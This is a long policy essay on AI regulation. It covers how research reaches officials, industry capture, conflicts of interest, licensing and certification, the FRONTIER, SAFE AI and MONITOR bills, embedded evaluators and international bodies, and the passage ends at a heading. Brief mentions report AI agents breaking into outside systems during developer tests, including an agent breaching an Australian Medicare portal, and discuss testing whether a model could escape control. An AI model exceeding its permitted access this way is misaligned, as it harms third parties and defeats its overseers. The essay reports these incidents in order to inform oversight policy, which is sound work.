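*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments. In the first, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, could give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to get the results of a study on early childhood programmes. They gave up tickets worth about $36 on average, and more for larger studies. The results changed their estimates of how well such a programme would work on average, although about a quarter of the officials did not change theirs.

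The second experiment took place at a convention for 1,818 mayors in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained what earlier trials had found and handed out a short summary. The other 937 mayors received no invitation. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned local officials to ask whether their towns sent reminders.

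In the control group, 32 per cent of towns adopted the reform. Hjort and colleagues estimated that attending the session raised this by 10.3 percentage points. They compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, rather than attendees with everyone else, because the 38 per cent of invited mayors who attended may have been keener on reform than the rest. They attributed the whole difference to the attendees, so a gap of about 4 points between the two groups implied an effect of roughly 10 points for each mayor who attended.

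The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the policy was cheap, easy and uncontroversial, and that some mayors may have acted because they learned that such letters existed rather than because of the evidence. A bill on frontier AI has to pass a legislature and overcome well-funded opponents, so a 45-minute talk would probably achieve less.

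Evidence from American federal agencies is less encouraging. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Agencies must consider public comments on a proposed rule, and they often cite them in the final version. In about two thirds of these citations, the agency had not changed the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments they reject partly to protect the rule in court. A citation does not by itself show that a researcher's comment made a difference.

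### Does the new rule work better?

Hjort and colleagues had no data on whether the towns that sent letters collected more tax. They expected the letters to work because of earlier trials. One in Peru had found that simple reminders increased compliance by 10 per cent, and that reminders which also mentioned that most people pay on time increased it by 20 per cent. So the mayors heard about a policy that already had good evidence behind it.

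People who advise on AI rules rarely have comparable evidence. Nobody has compared a 72-hour deadline for incident reports with a 15-day one to see which prevents more harm. Experts and companies got changes made to the European code of practice and China's rules on training data, but that doesn't show that the final versions protect people better than the drafts.

Governments could test parts of a statute by experiment, though they can hardly assign a whole one at random. New York City, for example, could prepare two sets of instructions for auditing hiring tools, one written with statisticians and one without. It could give each set to 20 auditors and ask all 40 to examine the same deliberately biased program. If 16 auditors found the bias with the statisticians' instructions and only 7 with the others, the city would have direct evidence that the statisticians' advice had improved its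 rule.

### Lobbying and regulatory capture

Contact with experts can also make rules worse, especially when the experts work for the companies being regulated. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Under this definition, it is not capture when a company persuades a regulator to correct a faulty test, or when officials write a bad rule without industry influence.

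The team held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, in which companies steer governments towards some problems and away from others. They named direct advocacy in 13, influence through universities in 10, and control over information in 9. The interviewer had shown them a list of such methods, so these counts reflect which methods the experts recognised, not how much each one changes the law.

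Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. Most worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules designed to keep small competitors out. Only three interviews covered the use of AI policy to affect competition, although participants in public debate often treat this as the main danger.

Industry has more lobbyists. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and that industry hired 85 per cent of them. In the same year, senior members of the European Commission held 77 per cent of their registered meetings on AI with industry. These figures measure access and effort, but not whether regulators agreed to what companies requested.

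*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 methods of capture and finds 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most frequent argument on the companies' side was that regulation stifles innovation. Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they say they did not try to measure how much of it occurs. Their list is broad enough to include breaches of copyright and labour law, which a company can commit without having any influence over the regulator.

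Tran and colleagues examined a narrower question, whether companies overwhelm American agencies with technical evidence in public comments. They analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In a comment of typical length, businesses cited about four sources and universities cited nearly ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone allow companies to capture a regulator.

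However, companies may not need to put evidence in their comments. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies, so companies may leave the more formal arguments to them. Companies can also make their case in private meetings that may leave no public record. Still, the industry calls for evidence-based policy but supplies less of the evidence than almost anyone else.

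### Researchers who depend on companies

Many academics who study AI depend on companies for money, data or computing power, which may make them a weaker counterweight to lobbyists. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) defines a conflict of interest broadly, as any interest that tends to make someone's judgement less reliable. Under this definition, an academic who also works for a company has a conflict whether or not she acts on it. Such double posts are fairly rare. An earlier study cited in the paper found them among under 3 per cent to 4.6 per cent of authors, depending on the discipline.

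Funding and joint projects are more common, at least in the neighbouring field of social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that readers could identify a link to industry in 20 per cent of papers. The true share is probably higher, because authors decide what to disclose. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received funding or fellowships from the company. The paper also describes authors who disclosed money from a company but declared no competing interests. Some academics with substantial company funding edited or reviewed papers that mattered to that company.

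Policy advice has the same problem. Casper and colleagues found that a 2024 statement by 17 researchers calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of them had company ties. The five included Meta's vice-president for AI research and founders of several AI start-ups. A legislator could have found most of these jobs with a quick search, but would have had to think of checking.

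Money can affect the debate even if no researcher changes her mind. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them. Suppose 50 academics favour strict rules and 50 favour loose ones, and each writes one policy paper a year. If a company pays for 30 of the second group to write another, there will be 50 papers for strict rules and 80 for loose ones. All 130 papers are honest, but a busy official who reads a random selection will think most experts want loose rules. Disclosing the funding would help her a little, but public money for the other side's research, or for computing power that any university could use, would help more.

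### Technical answers to political questions

Researchers can also overreach by answering questions that research cannot settle, such as how many extra false alarms are worth accepting to find one more tumour. A statistician can work out the results of each setting of a scan-reading system, but she has no special authority to choose between the settings. If she simply recommends one, she makes that choice for the patients, perhaps without noticing.

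Companies sometimes have reason to encourage this. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else. A British policy expert said such arguments turn an issue in which many groups have a stake into a "technocratic discipline". Wei and colleagues add that technical discussion can also improve a rule, and it would be a mistake to avoid it. An official can ask the statistician for the results of several settings, then consult patients and doctors and choose a setting in public.

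### When experts disagree

A legislator who consults researchers will soon find that they disagree, as Bengio and Li did over California's SB 1047. She cannot settle such a dispute by reading their papers, and counting the experts on each side favours whichever side has more money to publicise its views. She may also hear only the experts her party prefers. Tran and colleagues cite a finding that congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties have only 5 per cent of their cited papers in common.

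It helps to find out whether the disagreement affects the decision. Suppose one expert puts the probability of an accident causing $10 billion of damage at 1 per cent, another puts it at 20 per cent, and a proposed safety measure would halve it. The measure would prevent an expected $50 million of damage by the first estimate and $1 billion by the second. If it costs $30 million, both experts should support it. If it costs $300 million, the legislator needs to know why their estimates differ.

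Experts may disagree because they have different data, in which case a regulator can require companies to publish more. They may also agree on the probabilities but differ on how much risk the public should accept, which is a decision for elected politicians. If neither explanation fits, the regulator can at least prefer rules that are easy to repeal and whose results will show, within a few years, which expert was closer to the truth.

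### Honest brokers and useful advice

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described two roles for experts in policy disputes. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy. An honest broker sets out the available options, including ones she dislikes, and leaves the choice to others. For example, an advocate might argue that every frontier model needs outside testing. A broker would compare the costs and risks of testing every model, testing only those with new abilities, and relying on the companies' own tests.

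Pielke considered both roles legitimate. He objected to experts who claim only to present the science while pushing a policy, because their audience cannot take the advocacy into account. Tran and colleagues use his distinction to interpret their results, but the number of sources in a comment does not reliably show its author's role. An advocate can cite forty papers that all support the same conclusion, and the study's data do not record which policies each comment favoured. A committee whose members disagree may make a better broker than any one expert, because few people can describe a policy they oppose as well as its supporters would.

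In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), David Cash and colleagues asked why decision-makers use some scientific advice and ignore the rest. From case studies in environmental and agricultural policy, they concluded that for advice to be used, people must see it as credible, relevant and legitimate. Credible advice is technically sound, relevant advice answers a question the decision-maker has, and legitimate advice comes from a process that treats the people affected fairly. They also found that efforts to improve one of these often weaken another.

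The two trials fit this account fairly well. The congressional programme began by asking staff what they needed, which made the advice relevant. The Brazilian session had the backing of well-known universities and of an association that the mayors already trusted. The EU's 2018 expert group shows the trade-off. Its company members knew which requirements engineers could meet, but critics saw the guidelines as the industry's own because the group had so many members from companies.

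### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Disclosing conflicts of interest is the simplest safeguard, but psychologists who tested it found discouraging results. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised did not correct for it enough. The participants were students, not legislators, but the experiment suggests that a conflict of interest can still distort advice after it is disclosed. For important decisions, a government should also find an adviser who has no conflict.

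*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) found that members of drug advisory committees who had financial ties only to the company whose product was under review were more likely to vote for it, while members with ties to several competing companies were not. Regulators who cannot find enough experts without industry ties for an AI panel might therefore give priority to excluding those with ties to only one developer.

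Mixed membership also requires money, as the EU's standards committees show. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, notes that the Canada Energy Regulator pays individuals and non-profit groups outside the industry to prepare evidence and attend hearings. An AI regulator could easily do the same, though no one seems to have tested whether such payments change decisions.

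Published dissent is also untested. A panel could print a minority opinion beside its advice, so that legislators would know how many members disagreed and why. Regulators can also publish their reasons. Von Knebel describes two Peruvian regulators that release a table with each final decision, explaining why they accepted or rejected each comment. Love's findings suggest that agencies might treat such a table as a legal formality, but outsiders could still use it to check whether a regulator accepts companies' suggestions more often than other people's.

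Fixed terms make it harder for a minister to dismiss an inconvenient adviser, but the evidence on people who move between government and industry is mixed. Von Knebel cites studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, which gives officials a reason to be strict. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more favourable to industry in their last year in office. If so, very short terms are a mistake, because the last year makes up more of the term. Agencies could appoint people for longer and keep them off cases involving any company with which they are discussing a job. A long ban on working in industry afterwards would be stricter, but it might put off the engineers regulators most need to hire.

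## Who should check that companies comply?

A law on AI needs someone to check whether companies obey it. A company's own staff know the most about its models, but they have a reason to report good news. Officials have less reason to do so, but few of them understand the technology. American proposals since 2016 would give this job to government agencies, private regulators licensed by the government, or outside evaluators who work inside the companies. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills that would set up such a system for frontier models.

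### An agency that certifies

Scherer's 2016 paper explained why AI would be hard to supervise and proposed a new agency to certify AI systems as safe. The agency's leaders would define AI and set the certification rules, and specialist staff would assess each system. Companies could still sell an uncertified system, but they would be strictly liable for any harm it caused. Victims would have to prove negligence only if the system was certified.

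Suppose a company expects to pay $20 million in damages under strict liability, but $4 million if it is certified and victims must prove negligence. Certification would save the company $16 million in damages, so it will apply if the tests cost $10 million. A company whose expected damages would fall from $8 million to $2 million will not apply, because it would save only $6 million. The companies with the most dangerous products therefore have the strongest reason to apply, which helps in an industry whose developers can be hard to find.

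The incentive fails if the company could never pay for the harm. A start-up with $5 million in the bank loses the same $5 million whether the damages are $50 million or $50 billion. Legislators could require developers to buy insurance, which would give insurers their own reason to inspect them. In the 1860s, American insurers started inspecting the steam boilers they covered. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, but nobody has the claims records to estimate the probability of an AI accident costing $10 billion. If the yearly probability is 1 in 1,000, the insurer must charge at least $10 million a year, and if it is 1 in 100, at least $100 million. Insurance is therefore a more promising check on scan readers and booking agents than on frontier models.

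### Licences for frontier models

A licensing agency would go further than Scherer's, because companies would need its approval to release a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested something similar to a Senate committee in 2023. A later U.S. Senate bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. They think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

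Supporters of licensing compare frontier models with medicines or nuclear plants, which society regulates before an accident happens. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common hazard scale, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Government agencies would publish the levels within six months, and each level would have its own safeguards. For example, a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen might need tighter security than one that could only explain textbook biology.

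An agency can license only what it knows how to test, and a licence based on weak tests could make the public too confident. An agency could begin with conditions that officials can verify, such as whether a company has protected its model's parameters from theft, and add tests of behaviour as researchers develop them. Few small companies can afford to train a frontier model, so the usual complaint that licences favour large companies is weaker here.

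When the check happens matters more than who does it. Several of the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during the developers' own tests, so a licence required only for release would not have stopped them.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposed that governments set the goals of regulation and private regulators compete to find the best ways of meeting them. Hadfield and Clark argued that legislatures lack technical knowledge, while standards bodies have plenty of engineers but no democratic authority to decide how much danger or discrimination the public should accept. The paper discloses both authors' ties to the industry: Gillian Hadfield was advising OpenAI, and Jack Clark is a founder of Anthropic.

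For driverless cars, the government would first set an outcome, such as no more than two accidents per million miles. Private regulators would apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve it. One might analyse data from every car for signs of risky driving, while another might inspect a sample of cars each month. Every car company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it could choose which one and switch later. The regulator would set detailed requirements and could fine the company for breaking them. The government would track accidents and could revoke a regulator's licence if cars under that regulator had, for example, three accidents per million miles.

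Private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency, since all of them must meet the government's goals. Hadfield and Clark expected this competition to attract investment in new monitoring technology, which they did not think the public sector would develop. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so a car company could sell in all of them under one set of inspections, even if each government set its own limit on accidents.

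A regulator that depends on its customers may treat them leniently. Hadfield and Clark acknowledged this risk and cited the credit rating agencies, which gave high ratings to bad investments before the financial crisis of 2008. They answered that governments must watch the results and be willing to revoke licences. They argued that this should be easier than regulating the industry directly, because officials would oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Each regulator would also have a reason to expose a competitor that was cheating.

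These replies work better for cars than for frontier models. Hadfield and Clark themselves warned that competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies built a type of AI. Outcomes are also much harder to observe. Suppose a private regulator oversees three developers for five years, and each developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of no catastrophe in that time is 86 per cent. If a better regulator cut each developer's yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, that chance would rise to 98.5 per cent. A government comparing the two regulators' records would probably see no difference.

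California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed a voluntary version in 2025. His bill, SB 813, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits for injury or property damage. It combined Hadfield and Clark's private regulators with Scherer's reward, but did not pass that year. Such legal protection makes it especially important that certifiers are strict, because victims could lose compensation if a certifier is lenient.

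### The FRONTIER Act

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compulsory version for the largest companies. They and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developers, each of which must also meet the duties of the tiers below:

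| Developer | Main duties in the July bill |
|---|---|
| Has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Retain a licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously |

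The auditor and the verifier would do different jobs. Suppose a company's framework promises to ask a model twenty questions to test whether it can help make a biological weapon. The auditor would confirm that the company had asked all twenty, while the verifier would have to judge whether twenty were enough.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of their tests and methods. Each developer in the top tier would then choose a verifier and have to give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials see the report.

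A verifier can lose its licence if its methods become obsolete or if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected. In the second case, it can keep the licence by showing that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, but the developer failed to act. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. It may also tempt them to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

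If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only if the Secretary found that the risk continued. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order.

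The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), writing about the bill's June draft, defended private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". That may be true of their methods, but the July bill also left them a political decision, because it accepts a developer's safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model seems to pass. Many people would refuse that gamble, and Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make this sort of choice. Congress or the new official could instead set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

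The new official could also raise the bill's thresholds for computing power and revenue, but not lower them. Congress would therefore have to amend the law if more efficient training brought dangerous models below the thresholds.

Other critics doubted that the government could run the scheme. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* pointed out that the bill establishes the Under Secretary in a single line among the definitions, then relies on that person to write most of the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. The bill does let members of the public report safety incidents confidentially, but an employee who learns that her company has misled its verifier may have no incident to report.

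### Evaluators inside the companies

While Congress debated, two developers voluntarily gave outsiders access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. The company compared them to resident bank examiners, officials who work for long periods inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

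OpenAI followed in mid-November by making agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

Evaluators inside a company can see how it uses a model before release, which a tester with access only to the finished product cannot. For example, they might learn that engineers had switched off a monitoring tool because it slowed their work. They can also start without waiting for a law, and legislators may be able to use their findings to decide what access to require.

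However, bank examiners have legal authority, so a bank cannot choose its examiner or end the examination, whereas an AI company grants access by agreement and may decline to renew it after a critical report. Redactions and delays to reports also need limits. A company may reasonably remove instructions for defeating a safeguard, but readers could not judge the result if it removed the number of times the safeguard had failed. A 60-day delay could make a report useless to customers if the company released the model after 30 days. An outside referee could settle such disputes quickly.

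*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would give independent examiners a formal role inside companies, and notes that the Pentagon already places its own staff in weapons factories to watch production. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate in September that audits must be mandatory and independent. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If companies choose and pay these auditors, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest that a group of economists studied in India.

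### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran in Gujarat. The state required highly polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

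With the state's pollution regulator, the economists randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years. They chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the dirtiest ones made most of the reduction.

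This is strong evidence against letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. It is weaker evidence for any single remedy, because the trial introduced several at once. A government that assigned evaluators at random but never checked their work might not get the same results.

The hardest part of emissions testing to copy for AI would be checking the testers' work. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare its result with the first team's, but nobody has a comparable measurement of how likely a model is to escape its developer's control. A regulator could still hire a second evaluator to repeat a sample of the tests. It could also give evaluators a model in which its staff had planted a flaw. If eight of ten evaluators found the flaw, the result would help the regulator judge both the method and the two evaluators who missed it.

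The trial also dealt mainly with auditors who had a reason to misreport something they could easily measure. An honest AI evaluator may still miss a dangerous ability because the right test does not exist, and independent pay does not fix that.

Random assignment is awkward when few evaluators are qualified, as the drafters of the European code of practice found. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator may also need months to understand one developer's systems, whereas Gujarat's auditors did fairly standard work. A regulator could choose at random among the organisations qualified for a particular risk and keep each in place for perhaps two years. Central payment is much easier to arrange because it doesn't require a large market of evaluators. The government could charge each developer a fee and pay the evaluator itself.

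Finally, the factories cut their pollution in a state where the regulator could punish them. Accurate reports on AI models will achieve less if nobody has the power to act on them.

### The November proposals

Trahan's revisions to the FRONTIER Act, released on 19 November, moved it closer to the Gujarat system. The government would assign evaluators instead of letting developers choose their own. It could also issue corrective orders to deal with a weakness before the risk became imminent. The revisions also create an Office of AI Security, which answers much of the complaint about the single line in the July bill.

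On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set fines for violations, and create emergency powers to stop a dangerous model (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Republican from Utah, said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. A discussion draft followed within about two weeks.

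Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts the strongest AI bills so far. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who checks | How the government can intervene | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed verifier chosen by the developer | Emergency orders of up to 90 days, renewable | Overridden on frontier safety |
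| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | Evaluator assigned by the government | Corrective orders; can block dangerous models | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act | New regulator and outside evaluators | Emergency powers to stop a model | Kept |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator | No release without approval | Kept |

Developers have been writing proposals too. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated among legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic then said it would revise the draft. Companies have every right to propose laws, and Anthropic knows a great deal about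 testing models, but the episode is a good reason for legislators to publish such drafts as soon as they receive them.

### Should federal law override the states?

Congress can pre-empt (override) state laws on the same subject. Companies want this because they would have one set of rules across the country. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed putting the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal statute and then pre-empting the states, a plan it called "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

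Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years but left states free to regulate use. Trahan's office argued that state attorneys general would help enforce the federal rules, so enforcement would continue even under a passive federal administration. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the draft would turn the current minimum for state laws into a federal maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

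The July bill narrowed the override to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It preserved state laws that protect children or regulate how people use AI. In some ways, it was stricter than the laws it would have replaced. California gives companies 15 days to report most critical incidents, whereas the July bill gave them 72 hours and added the outside audits that California's legislature had removed. The states would have lost little protection at first, but they could not have responded if the federal rules became outdated.

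The cost of complying with different state laws depends on what they require. If one state requires an incident report within 15 days and another within 72 hours, a company can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. If three states each require a separate auditor with its own methods, the company has to pay for three audits of the same model. Differences between state laws are therefore a reasonable argument for national audit standards, but a much weaker argument for preventing states from requiring faster incident reports.

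By November, the politics had changed. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and none of the three bills would pre-empt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues describe as a remarkable shift. The Senate may still take a different view. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters story, reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would override state AI laws, make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe models. The negotiators had not agreed on who would run the safety tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts.

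If Congress does override the states, it should avoid a gap between the state and federal duties. The July bill gave large developers at least a year to publish their safety frameworks. It gave the top tier at least a year to hire a verifier, counted from when the first verifier was licensed. If state duties ended on the day the president signed the law, the largest companies could spend that time under weaker rules than they have now. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until the federal duty that replaces it begins.

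## Which international bodies exist, and what can they do?

Even the strictest American law would do little for other governments. Australia had no say in how OpenAI supervised the agent that breached its Medicare portal, and no international body was responsible for warning Australia. Many international bodies now work on AI, but most publish reports, hold meetings or compare test methods. Outside the EU, none can inspect an AI company or order it to withdraw a model.

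### The jobs an international body could do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out which tasks might need international bodies. Its eleven authors came from universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They pointed out that a country can regulate its own companies well and still suffer when someone misuses a model built abroad. Governments may also hesitate to regulate alone because they fear losing business to countries that don't.

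"International Institutions for Advanced AI" lists eight tasks, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as chips, and groups them into four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps check compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced systems for countries that companies serve badly, much as the public-private partnership Gavi does with vaccines. An AI Safety Project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, would give leading researchers computing power and access to models.

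Ho and colleagues acknowledged difficulties with their proposals. A model good enough to find security flaws in a hospital's software could also help someone attack the hospital, so the Collaborative might spread danger along with benefits. The Safety Project would depend on companies for access to models, and might draw scarce researchers away from the laboratories where they are most useful. A standards organisation would work slowly in a field where frontier models become outdated and widely available within a year.

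In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) sorted 49 proposals for new bodies into seven models. Three of these roughly divide the work of the Governance Organization in the earlier scheme, and another covers emergency response, which that scheme did not treat separately. They also warned that governments have increasingly preferred to extend existing institutions and sign non-binding agreements, so a plan modelled on an organisation founded decades ago may be harder to carry out than it looks.

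| Job, following Maas and Villalobos | Closest institution in Ho and colleagues | Who does it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Commission on Frontier AI | UN scientific panel; International AI Safety Report |
| Political agreement and norms | Advanced AI Governance Organization | UN Global Dialogue; G7; OECD; Council of Europe |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization | G7 reporting framework; international network of testing institutes |
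| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Advanced AI Governance Organization | No worldwide body |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | None | No body yet; Canada has proposed one |
| Joint research | AI Safety Project | The international network, mainly on test methods |
| Sharing of benefits and access | Frontier AI Collaborative | World AI Cooperation Organization, which is just starting |

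Governments have been quickest to set up the kinds of international bodies that commit them to the least. A country can join a discussion or nominate a scientist without changing its laws, but a body that enforced standards would need power over companies, and one that responded to emergencies would need information that companies prefer to keep private.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It appointed the forty members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve in a personal capacity. Each year they publish a report summarising existing research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, and they can publish shorter briefs in between.

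In 2018, France and Canada proposed an intergovernmental panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. According to Maas and Villalobos, the proposal became the Global Partnership on AI, a looser group of governments and experts.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the new panel with the IPCC. In the IPCC, governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. A full IPCC cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year, and governments do not approve its findings.

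Developing countries had asked for a way for governments to guide the panel and for a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any such influence. Both sides had a reasonable case. If governments had to approve a sentence stating that AI agents have broken into computer systems during safety tests, a government with a large AI industry might insist on weaker wording. But after agreeing to the text, it could hardly dismiss the finding at the next negotiation. The AI panel can publish the stronger sentence, but a government that dislikes it can ignore it.

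Requiring governments to approve a yearly report would probably be a mistake. The IPCC's approval meetings have become more difficult as climate change has become more political, and a one-year delay would make a report on frontier models nearly useless. The panel could get some of the benefit of approval by inviting governments to comment publicly and publishing its replies.

The panel's speed has drawbacks too. It first met on 3 March 2026 and issued a preliminary report in July, about four months later. By comparison, the IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cite had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. The researcher Huw Roberts has pointed out that the IPCC could also build on almost twenty years of earlier international assessments. AI has no such series of assessments, and experts still disagree about basic questions such as whether advanced AI could cause human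 extinction.

Access to data may be a worse problem. Climate scientists can measure temperatures and emissions themselves, but much of what outsiders know about the agent incidents of 2026 came from the companies whose agents were involved. The panel can ask a company for its records but cannot require the company to provide them.

Governments broadly agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Oweke doubts that it can be, because four of the forty members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. That is 10 per cent, whereas companies and their lobby groups held half the seats in the EU's 2018 expert group. But the 10 per cent covers only main employers, so it leaves out academics whose research a company pays for.

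The UN resolution that created the panel requires members to declare conflicts of interest, but Oweke calls the text vague. Governments could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they left open how the panel would settle its rules of procedure. In the IPCC, a meeting of all the member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Since experiments suggest that disclosure alone does not remove bias, the panel would do well to keep company employees from drafting passages about their own employers' products. Those employees could still answer the writers' technical questions.

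### The Global Dialogue

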